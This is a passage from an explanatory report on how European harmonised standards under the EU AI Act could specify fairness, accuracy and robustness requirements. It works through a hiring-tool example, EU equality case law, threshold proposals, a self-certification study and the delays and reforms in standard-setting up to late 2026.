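The chain could satisfy one of the other measures by changing the cut-off score for group B. The table shows what might happen if it kept group A's cut-off the same. The 520 and 260 selections are illustrative because the exact split between qualified and unqualified applicants would depend on the tool.

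| | Group A | Group B: equal error rates | Group B: equal selection | Group B: equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 520 | 380 | 520 | 260 |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80% | 80% (320 of 400) | 90% (360 of 400) | 60% (240 of 400) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10% | 10% (60 of 600) | 27% (160 of 600) | 3% (20 of 600) |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 92% | 84% | 69% | 92% |

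Equal selection gives B as many places as A, but almost a third of those selected are unqualified. With equal precision, the chain gets equally reliable recruits from each group, but qualified people in B then have a much lower chance of being accepted.

### What the standard would have to decide

A standard first has to specify which of these measures a provider must equalise, or at least report. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the existing report on bias in AI, lists equalised odds, demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and two related measures side by side. As a technical report, it can't require any of them. If prEN 18283 also only lists the measures, two providers with identical tools could each pick the measure that their tool satisfies.

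For hiring, there is a good argument for starting with the acceptance rate of qualified applicants, because a qualified person who is turned away has the clearest complaint. But this rate depends on who counts as qualified. Suppose managers' biased ratings led the chain to label 100 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the tool accepts 10% of them, as it does of others with that label. Group B then has 500 qualified applicants, of whom the tool accepts 320 + 10 = 330, or 66%. Using its own labels, the chain would still calculate 80%. A standard that required equal error rates without an independent check of the labels could therefore certify a tool that reproduces the managers' bias.

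Statistical parity needs no labels, so it doesn't have this weakness. A ratio of 0.73 is a good reason to check whether the 600 and the 400 are real, though it doesn't prove unfairness. The two measures therefore work better together than alone.

The standard also has to define the groups. Suppose the chain tests 100 qualified people in each of four categories, and the tool accepts 90 younger women, 70 older women, 70 younger men and 90 older men. The acceptance rate is then 80% for women, men, younger people and older people, so the chain would find nothing wrong unless it combined sex and age. Mittelstadt warns equality bodies that providers may ignore biases against such intersecting groups when deciding which biases are unwanted. Testing every combination soon produces groups too small to measure, so the drafters would need a rule for choosing which combinations to test.

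To reach equal selection in the table, the tool has to apply a lower cut-off to members of B, which means treating individuals differently because of their group. EU law permits this only within narrow limits. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia, because the employer there had to consider each man's individual circumstances. A different cut-off for each group is as automatic as the Bremen rule, and it would also favour people with lower scores. A standard that recommended separate cut-offs could therefore lead providers to discriminate unlawfully.

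Better data would often be a safer remedy. If the tool makes mistakes about group B because its training data included few careers like theirs, more examples could raise its accuracy without a separate cut-off.

Without choosing one measure for everybody, the drafters could still require the provider to report the counts behind all three measures, check the labels, test combinations of characteristics where there is enough data, and record why it preferred one measure. These requirements would set a procedure and ensure some disclosure, but they would leave open how large a gap is acceptable and who is entitled to choose the measure.

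### Why EU law resists a formula

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no formula could settle questions of fairness in line with EU law. The law prohibits direct discrimination, such as rejecting someone because of their sex, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. In an indirect case, a court has to decide whom to compare with whom, how large a disadvantage counts, and whether the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

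The Court of Justice has set no general threshold for the second question and leaves much of the assessment to national courts. Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength, because what equality requires varies with context and changes over time. A fairness metric built into software fixes the answers before anyone knows the facts of the case. They also point out that people often recognise discrimination by intuition or by comparing themselves with others, and that a rejected applicant can do neither without seeing how the algorithm treats other people.

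A British case shows that courts need more than a ratio to decide whether a rule discriminates. Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. In 1999 the Court of Justice held that this gap did not appear large enough to show discrimination, but that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted. The following year a majority of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found that the gap had persisted and was large enough to need a justification, but accepted the one the government gave. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, much closer to equality than the hiring tool's 0.73. US federal guidelines of 1978, which took a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, would have flagged the hiring tool but not the British rule.

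Despite the title of their paper, Wachter and colleagues propose a statistical measure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence for courts. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones. In the hiring example, people from B make up 56% of those the tool rejects (620 of 1,100) and 42% of those it accepts (380 of 900), a disparity of 14 percentage points.

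The next step is to repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Among qualified applicants, B makes up 40% of those accepted (320 of 800) and 40% of those rejected (80 of 200). Among unqualified applicants, it makes up 60% of both. The disparity disappears within each group, so a court would have to decide whether "qualified" is a legitimate basis for comparison. It may well not be if biased managers labelled the applicants. This judgement is harder to automate than the calculation.

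#### Does the argument count against a standard?

One reply is that a standard can leave legal judgments to the courts. In Mittelstadt's own handbook, which is close to this position, the standards are expected to provide ways to measure bias but not to determine which biases are illegal or unethical. Measurements would still be useful to equality bodies. Under Article 77 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, these bodies can obtain a provider's documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The standards will largely determine what that documentation contains. If prEN 18283 requires acceptance rates by group, an equality body will have figures that no rejected applicant could collect.

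A harder objection is that somebody fixes the answers in advance anyway. The hiring tool already has a cut-off score when it goes on sale, and courts will hear only the few cases that applicants bring, years later. Wachter and colleagues are right that a fixed rule would sometimes be wrong, but when a standard leaves the choice to context, in practice the provider makes it, and often no judge reviews it.

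Some questions also have settled answers. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums. An auditor can check whether a pricing model uses sex as an input without any theory of fairness. Deman recounts how, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated applicants' nationality as a risk factor, and how tens of thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud. A requirement to list and justify the algorithm's inputs would have exposed the problem before any debate about fairness metrics.

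Systems that use protected characteristics directly are the easy cases, but most systems use facts that correlate with those characteristics, such as a postcode that largely reveals ethnic origin. Davis and Schmidt note that in its 2023 request, the Commission asked for procedures to detect the potential for such proxy discrimination. A standard can require the provider to test how well the inputs predict group membership, but it can't rule out every predictive input, since almost anything about a person's career reveals something about their age.

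Davis and Schmidt expect the drafters to struggle to write rules that are specific enough to help providers but flexible enough for the variety of AI systems. Deman would expect less of the standards, since she reads the Act as treating bias as a technical problem and leaving the judgement on discrimination to existing equality law. She also finds a gap in how the Act treats emergent bias, which appears only after people start using a system, for instance because the mix of applicants changes.

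The division is mostly right, but it isn't exact. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", so they have to anticipate a legal judgement. And if a cited standard names a metric, companies will be tempted to treat a pass as proof that they don't discriminate. The presumption of conformity doesn't protect them in this way, because it covers the AI Act and not the equality directives. An applicant from group B could still take the chain to court and cite the ratio of 0.73 from the chain's test file. The chain could answer from the same file that it accepted 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but the judge would want to know who had decided which applicants were qualified.

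## How specific a requirement has to be

A judge can assess the chain's hiring tool on the facts of one case, but a committee has to write its standard before anyone knows those facts. The Commission's checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and the surest way to do that is to give a number. But a general standard on accuracy has to cover systems as different as skin cancer detectors, hiring tools and systems that pick out travellers for questioning at a border.

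Suppose the standard required every high-risk system to be right at least 95% of the time:

- Skin cancer: if 2 in 1,000 moles are melanomas, a program that calls every mole harmless is right 99.8% of the time. It would pass without finding a single cancer.
- Border control: a system that is right 95% of the time would pass, although it makes 50,000 mistakes for every million travellers.
- Hiring: a tool that is right 92% of the time would fail, even if recruiters reading the same applications are right only 85% of the time.

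The 99.8% figure comes from a claim about a real skin cancer app. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain how little a high score can mean. The app may be good, but the figure doesn't establish that.

The JRC wanted requirements to be both prescriptive and applicable across sectors. Tamponi and colleagues, in *Lost in Vagueness*, call this combination hardly feasible. They prefer the wording of M/593, the Commission's first request, which allowed specifications for particular uses. Where a standard couldn't cover every purpose, M/593 asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. These options help providers who want to do well, but they also let less scrupulous providers pick whichever one their system passes.

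### Can a general standard set thresholds?

Bisconti and Galisai think that general standards can't set meaningful performance thresholds, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agree that uniform ones cannot work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A threshold fixes how many errors are tolerable.
2. How many are tolerable depends on the harm they do and on the people and procedures around the system.
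3. Both differ from one use to another.
4. A general standard applies to every use.
5. Any number in it would therefore be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.
6. So a general standard should set no thresholds.

The opening premise is true of performance thresholds, but a standard can also set thresholds for evidence. A hospital and a border agency may tolerate different error rates, yet neither can learn its error rate from 20 test cases, so a standard could set the same minimum confidence level for both.

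The claim that tolerable error depends on the setting is well supported. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year and everyone else relies on a general practitioner to spot suspicious moles. If a melanoma detector replaces the dermatologists' check-ups, it has to perform better than they do. If it only supports the general practitioners, lower performance may be enough. This is a problem for sector standards, because a single threshold for "healthcare" would be wrong for one of these uses, even within the same hospital.

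A general standard can apply to every use and still set stricter requirements for some than for others. IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, has four safety levels. For systems that work continuously, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest less than one per 100 million. Engineers determine the level they need from the hazards. Committees for rail, machinery and the process industries have written their own versions of the standard.

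An AI standard could copy this only if there were an agreed scale of harm. Engineers can roughly rank injuries and deaths, but there is no accepted way to rank a wrongful loan refusal against an hour's wrongful questioning at a border. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists discrimination and invasion of privacy among the harms hard to address in standards. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk in its impact assessment for the Act or in its later guidelines. Fixed levels are therefore more realistic for physical injury than for harm to rights.

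A threshold can also be relative, such as "no worse than the procedure it replaces". An ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness already suggests that an AI system automating a human activity should not perform worse than people do. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, object that the report does not specify whether this means speed, accuracy or reliability. It is also unclear whether to compare the system with an average professional or the best one, and there is no human baseline for a system that does something new.

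A standard could even set an absolute minimum, if it is low enough. For example, it could require every classifier to have a higher balanced accuracy than a rule that ignores its input. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct answers in each category. The program that calls every mole harmless gets 0% of melanomas and 100% of harmless moles right, so it scores 50%. A detector that gets 90% of each right scores 90%, although its ordinary accuracy is also 90%, lower than the first program's 99.8%.

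The argument therefore rules out a single error limit for all systems, but not requirements for minimum evidence, comparison with existing practice or a minimum level of performance that excludes useless systems. The hospital still couldn't work out from these how many missed melanomas are too many.

### Four ways to choose the limit

Suppose a detector finds 85% of melanomas. The table shows who would decide whether that is enough under four approaches.

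| Approach | Who decides whether 85% is enough | When the limit can change |
|---|---|---|
| The provider sets and justifies it | The detector's maker | Whenever the maker revises its criteria |
| A sector standard sets it | A committee of specialists | When the committee revises the standard |
| The standard requires disclosure | The hospital | With each purchase |
| A repository collects current benchmarks | The maker, guided by the repository | Whenever the repository's managers update it |

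JTC 21's draft on risk management lets the provider set the limit. But Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to justify its performance measures and state the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the provider also chooses which measures to use, how to combine them and which data to test on before it sets a threshold.

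Any of these can matter as much as the threshold. A popular combined measure, the F-score, merges precision (*P*) with recall (*R*), which here is the share of melanomas found:

*F* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* ÷ (*β*²*P* + *R*)

Setting *β* to 1 treats the two equally, and a higher *β* gives more weight to recall.

| | Precision | Recall | *F* with *β* = 1 | *F* with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20% | 95% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
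| Detector B | 95% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

With *β* = 1, the two detectors get the same F-score, although A misses 5 melanomas in 100 and B misses 80, so no threshold on that score could separate them. An assessor needs to see precision and recall separately, and a general standard could require reporting both without setting a limit for either.

With a sector standard, the maker would no longer choose the limit. Dermatologists could set one minimum recall for systems that replace check-ups and another for systems that support general practitioners. But the Act's high-risk uses range from grading exams to border control, and each would need its own experts and negotiations. JTC 21 has already had trouble finishing the general standards. Standards for a type of technology, such as computer vision, can't replace sector standards, because the same image classifier may be used to detect tumours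 or shoplifters.

Laux and colleagues would leave the limit out of the standard and standardise the evidence instead. They doubt that committees can settle hard questions of value, citing ISO 26000, on social responsibility. ISO's consumer committee wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. An advisory group that included representatives of business, labour and civil society recommended guidance instead, and ISO agreed.

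The alternative, which they call "ethical disclosure by default", would require every provider to run a minimum set of tests and document the results in a standard form. Depending on the standard, the documents could cover bias, explanations, the data and model, impact assessments and the provider's ethical decisions. Buyers, people affected by the system, civil society groups, lawyers, courts and regulators could request these documents.

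Disclosing test results would suit a hospital that employs a statistician and can choose between several detectors. It would help the retail chain's applicants less, because the chain is both provider and deployer of its tool, and applicants who obtained the results still couldn't change the cut-off score. Disclosure also needs its own precise rules, since a hospital can't compare two detectors if each maker picked its own test images. The proposal is meant to go beyond the Act's reporting duties, but a harmonised standard exists to support the Act's requirements, so new public disclosure duties may need a change in the law.

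Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems. European standards organisations would maintain it, and providers could propose additions. One existing benchmark, WILDS, tests how well models perform on data that differ from their training data. Benchmarks can become obsolete within months, so a repository that managers can update quickly has an advantage over a standard.

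However, keeping it current would be hard. The OECD already has a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as out of date. Developers can also train their models on a public benchmark, which makes its scores misleading.

Giving the repository legal force would create another problem. Under the drafting rules reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, a dated reference to the repository would fix it at one edition, while an undated reference would mean the latest edition and so let the repository's managers change the requirements after the Commission had assessed the standard. Tamponi and colleagues avoid this by making providers' contributions informative only, but then following them brings no presumption of conformity.

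### The layered proposals

Bisconti and Galisai propose combining general and sector standards. The general standard would define the test methods and leave "hooks" where sector profiles insert their own limits. For robustness, the methods could include testing on unfamiliar data, under stress and for calibration, meaning whether a model's answers are right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A clinical profile for triage would set the minimum share of sick patients the system must recognise and of healthy patients it must clear, at stated rates of disease. A rail profile could use the same methods with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

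They also adapt reproducible testing to systems whose results vary slightly between runs. The provider would declare how much variation to expect and supply the software environment for repeating the test. If the provider reported 92% with a variation of one point, a laboratory result of 91.4% would confirm the claim and 89% would contradict it. With a declared variation of five points, 89% would also confirm it. The standard therefore has to limit the variation a provider may declare.

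Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that a safeguard could go unchecked if, for example, a health authority and a digital authority each assumed that the other was checking it. To prevent this, they recommend that authorities cooperate and share training. Knowing what to do before a profile exists is harder. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and monitoring it for harm. With a hiring tool, the first applicants would then risk being wrongly rejected, and monitoring might never reveal those errors.

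Tamponi and colleagues propose layers that specify in more detail what to test. Each domain would have a list of disturbances organised by use, data and model, with their causes and possible remedies. A list for hiring could include scanned and translated CVs, so a provider could no longer omit either from its tests because its tool handled them badly. The repository would recommend tests for each disturbance. Providers could then test their systems under realistic conditions in regulatory sandboxes.

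Such a list supplies the disturbances in the definition of robustness but not the tolerated loss. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on thresholds, but the provider would still select them. They also call for an exhaustive list while accepting that nobody can identify every risk, so the provider would still need to look for disturbances missing from the list. The two proposals complement each other well, since one supplies the disturbances and the other the limits. Both, though, require a committee to do a great deal of work for each sector.

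### One requirement in three versions

A small company that sells CV-screening software might face any of these requirements:

- Loose: the system shall have an appropriate level of robustness.
- Procedural: the provider shall list the disturbances found in its risk analysis, set and justify a limit for each before testing, and report whether the system meets it.
- Numerical: when at least 2,000 CVs are scanned, misspelt, unusually laid out or translated, the system shall assess at least 90% correctly under each disturbance. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval shall meet this limit.

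The costs in the table are illustrative and assume that an hour's work costs €50.

| Version | What an assessor can check | What could still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | The company has written something about robustness | Almost any result can pass | €800 |
| Procedural | The list matches the risk analysis, the limits predate the test and the results meet them | The company sets a lenient limit or runs a small test | €9,000 |
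| Numerical | The assessor gets the same figures by recalculating or repeating the test | The software fails on a disturbance outside the list | €24,500 |

The loose version takes 16 hours of writing. The procedural version takes 60 hours of analysis and planning, 40 hours of testing, and 80 hours for two reviewers to establish the correct answers for 400 CVs, with each reviewer spending six minutes per CV. The numerical version needs only ten hours of planning, because the committee has already chosen the disturbances and limits, but reviewing 2,000 CVs takes 400 hours and testing takes 80. Reviewing would take far longer if the company could not reuse the reviewers' answers for every altered copy of a CV.

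The loose version is the cheapest unless an authority disagrees with the company about what is "appropriate". The JRC expects clear and precise requirements to reduce effort and uncertainty, especially for small companies. In this example, that depends on who pays for the data. Without shared data, the strictest requirement favours large companies. If a public laboratory kept one reviewed set of CVs and tested every company's software on it, the numerical version would cost this company €4,500 plus the laboratory's fee, which could be less than the cost of the procedural version. The laboratory would have to keep the CVs secret so that nobody could train on them.

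The numerical version belongs in a standard for hiring software because it deals with misspellings, which don't apply to systems that read chest X-rays. The procedural version could go into a general standard. The drafters could make it much stricter by adding a minimum confidence level and requiring the lower bound to meet the provider's limit. A small test would then no longer help a weak system pass. The provider could still set a lenient limit but would have to defend it openly.

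### A self-certified emotion recognition system

Until the standards are ready, a provider can test its system against a private catalogue. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried this in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* with software for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expressions. The software classifies faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. The researchers rebuilt the original model because its developers no longer maintained it, then looked for faults and improved it.

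The researchers used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works as a detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness. Other subjects also carried medium risk, but the researchers ran out of time to assess them.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
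|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the possible answers. With four answers the maximum is about 1.39, so the original model spread its confidence almost evenly. The researchers could not see this from the model's documented accuracy and found it only by testing the model. They also found that the original images came without information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for bias. They added this information, included more images and simulated conditions such as poor lighting and head coverings. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the change of images, since the two accuracy figures come from different test data.

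The improved model passed on both subjects. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, and the researchers accepted gaps of 3.6 percentage points between women and men and up to 7.9 between racial groups. But accuracy was only 45.6% for people aged 70 or over and 54.9% on blurred images. If the 60% minimum had applied to every age group or every disturbance, the model would have failed. Autischer and colleagues accepted the result for older people because they could find no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that for other uses, a provider would have to resolve the problem before certification.

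The researchers also counted the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. If 78.7% is the average over all the test images, the model's confidence is now about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy. That gap would count as a fault in a calibration test like the one Bisconti and Galisai propose.

The catalogue helped the researchers build a better model, but it is not a harmonised standard, so passing it gives no presumption of conformity and does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires. Emotion recognition also counts as a biometric use, so without harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute rules, a company selling such software would need a notified body to assess it. That body would have no common European threshold for deciding whether 45.6% accuracy for older people is "appropriate".

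## What happens when standards are late or inadequate

The standard on accuracy is late, as are most of the others the Commission requested, so a company selling emotion recognition software has no European threshold to aim for. CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August, but the two bodies missed that too. They then aimed for the fourth quarter of 2026, but by early December only EN 18286, on quality management, had met that target.

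### Why the standards are late

The Commission mainly blames a shortage of technical expertise. Experts usually work on standards alongside their jobs, and their employers pay for their time. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, therefore suggests tax incentives for companies that take part.

CEN-CENELEC cited its duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. Consensus takes time. The risk management draft, for example, drew 400 requests to reconsider parts of it. The law was also late. JTC 21 received its first request in May 2023 but had no final text of the Act until July 2024, nine months before the original deadline for the standards. Researchers also still disagree about some of the science, such as how to explain a model's decision.

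Scarce expertise and unsettled science probably explain more of the difference in progress between drafts than the consensus procedure and the late law, which affected every draft. The quality management draft, for which the drafters could adapt existing standards, finished first. The drafts on accuracy and robustness, which depend most on technical expertise and new test methods, are among the last.

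The first deadline was also unrealistic. The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026), but it gave JTC 21 less than two years for a new subject. EN 18286 took just over three years from the first request to adoption, which is quick by comparison, although the Commission's average may start from a different point.

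### The October 2025 package

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the drafts, would then receive them for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

The package also allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote and publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

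The timetable of EN 18286 gives an idea of how much time this could save:

| Stage | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry, from 30 October 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 84 |
| Revision, formal vote and adoption | 12 July 2026 | 171 |
| Commission assessment and citation | 14 October 2026 | 94 |

Skipping the formal vote shortens only the middle stage, which took about half of the 349 days. EN 18286 could not skip it because its draft failed the enquiry vote. If the draft had passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published the standard early in 2026 and left the 1,288 comments on it for the next version. If that version took as long as the first, the corrections would have taken almost another year to gain legal effect.

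The short route skips the final vote, so national members give up their chance to check the corrected text. Suppose a member votes in favour at the enquiry but asks the drafters to fix a test that different laboratories can't reproduce. Normally, it could vote against the final text if the test were still faulty. Under the short route, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard with the faulty test in it.

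The Commission's assessment before the enquiry, which ETUC reported, partly makes up for this loss, but a small team of officials is unlikely to notice everything that experts from 34 countries would.

The consumer organisation ANEC insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It was commenting on the wider reform of EU standardisation, but the objection also applies to the drafting group. CEN-CENELEC respond that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests before deciding.

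This answer addresses participation better than transparency. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, so most outsiders first see a draft at the enquiry. Under the short route, nobody may revise the draft after the enquiry. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve transparency in this area (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

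### New dates for the high-risk duties

Lawmakers also allowed more time for the standards to be finished. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. For the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The regulation cites the missing standards as one of the reasons.

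In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. The dates now fixed would have been the latest possible start dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the change as replacing a "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism" with fixed delays.

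Under the proposal, the retail chain's hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 June 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that enough support was available. Under the final text, it has until December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready. The duties may therefore start later than under the proposal, but companies can plan for a known date.

Fixed dates also give companies less reason to delay the standards. Under the proposal, companies taking part in JTC 21 could have postponed their own duties, up to the final date, by slowing down the drafts. Now the duties start even if the standards are late, and a company without a standard to follow has to defend its own methods.

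The extra time may still not be enough. If the standards on accuracy and robustness take as long as EN 18286 did to go from the opening of the enquiry to legal effect, their enquiries would have to open by 18 December 2026 for the standards to take effect by 2 December 2027, when the duties start. Providers would still have no time to apply them beforehand.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. A later date doesn't help providers who find the duties too heavy, but it does help those who accept them and don't yet know how an authority will judge their tests.

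The delay harms the people affected by these systems. In the example used earlier, the chain's tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year, or about 267 over the 16-month delay. Equality law still protects them, but until December 2027 the AI Act doesn't require the chain to look for the fault.

### What a provider can use instead

| Substitute | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
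| Common specifications | Presumption of conformity with the requirements they cover | No announced plan for high-risk AI |
| Commission guidance | Shows how the Commission reads the Act, but gives no presumption | Several guidelines due |
| International standards | Can support a provider's case, but give no presumption by themselves | Available for some subjects |
| The provider's own evidence | The provider has to show that it meets the requirement | Always possible |

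Only common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself, have the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. Under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission may adopt them if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. The power also requires that no standard on the subject has been cited and that none is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline, so whether the Commission can adopt common specifications now depends largely on what counts as "reasonable".

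Common specifications are harder to ignore than harmonised standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

In its 2025 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory, but it mentioned only guidance for gaps caused by delay. That position does not seem to have changed, since in October 2026 European Parliament Research described the missed deadlines and the unfinished standards without mentioning common specifications.

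The Commission's stated remedy for a late standard is guidance, which is weaker than its remedy for an inadequate one. Guidance can explain what "appropriate" robustness means, but a provider who follows it gains no presumption of conformity.

The guidance announced so far may not cover the hardest questions. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). In the 2024 text, these paragraphs let companies combine their AI Act duties with similar duties under other EU laws. This could save a medical device manufacturer a lot of duplicate paperwork, but it won't help the retail chain decide how many scanned CVs to test.

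The Commission has good reasons to be reluctant to write common specifications. It would need many of the same scarce experts, and it could face copyright problems. The Swedish trade board, Kommerskollegium, warns in *Common Specifications* that they could either exclude international standards, which would weaken global alignment, or reproduce them without compensation, which could lead to legal disputes. For logging, the European draft relies on an ISO/IEC standard, so the Commission would have to get permission to use that text or write its own.

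The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It instead points providers to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year. The code shows that a quicker procedure is possible, but it gives no presumption of conformity. It also addresses a small number of model developers, whereas high-risk systems range from exam grading to border control.

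### The October 2026 reform proposal

According to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten", its list of the biggest barriers in the EU's single market. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, numbered COM(2026) 780 according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note. The new regulation would replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs how the Commission requests standards and cites them.

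According to EUbusiness, the main changes would be:

- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure"
- interim documents that companies could use to support conformity while the full standard is still in development
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions
- contributions from other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised
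- stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities
- free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories

The Commission expects the faster procedures to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal also includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence, according to Adach (2026) in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, welcomes the reform, partly because the current rules have adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies such as software.

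The interim documents could be useful for AI because they would let JTC 21 issue agreed rules on sample sizes and confidence levels for robustness tests while it negotiates the rest of the standard. How useful they would be depends on their legal effect. If they brought a presumption of conformity, the reform would give partial texts almost as much legal force as finished ones.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes common specifications as a back-up for when full standards are not ready. This is broader than the Commission's 2025 position on AI, which linked them to finished standards that prove inadequate. If the Commission applied the broader approach to AI, a long delay alone could justify using them.

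The reform will probably come too late for the first AI standards, because the Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. The Swedish trade board reports that even the Commission doesn't expect the reform to solve the system's immediate difficulties.

Small businesses support the aims of the proposed regulation but worry about their own role. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued by three organisations representing small businesses, calls for stronger representation. One of the three, SMEunited, had earlier warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. In its position on the revision, Orgalim opposed penalties for delays at the drafting stage. A penalty would do little to help a committee that is short of experts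 and could encourage it to submit an unfinished text.

### Too slow or too hasty?

The argument for writing standards quickly is that AI changes faster than committees can write. When the Commission sent its first request in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old, and few companies were selling agents that could carry out long tasks. Even a standard finished in four years would describe an earlier generation of systems. Delay is also hardest on small firms, which can't easily pay for the lawyers and testers needed to defend their own methods.

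The argument against rushing standards is that a weak one, once cited, relieves providers of having to justify their tests. Correcting a weak standard is also slow. A member state or the Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

A weak standard is usually worse than a late one for people affected by AI systems, as long as authorities examine providers' evidence. If an authority has too few staff to do so, a provider without a standard may face no effective check, and even a modest requirement for reproducible tests would be an improvement.

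Of the two shortcuts in the October 2025 package, skipping the revision after the enquiry is riskier than using a small drafting group. A small group can save months, and its mistakes can still be found during the enquiry. Without the revision, mistakes that have already been found are published anyway. Revising EN 18286 and voting on it again took less than six months, which is short compared with the 16 months by which lawmakers postponed the duties.

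## Who may settle value choices in a standard

Some critics think CEN and CENELEC shouldn't make some of these decisions at all, so a faster procedure doesn't satisfy them. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a few months after the Commission proposed the law. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in the standards, which private organisations would write and the European Parliament could not veto.

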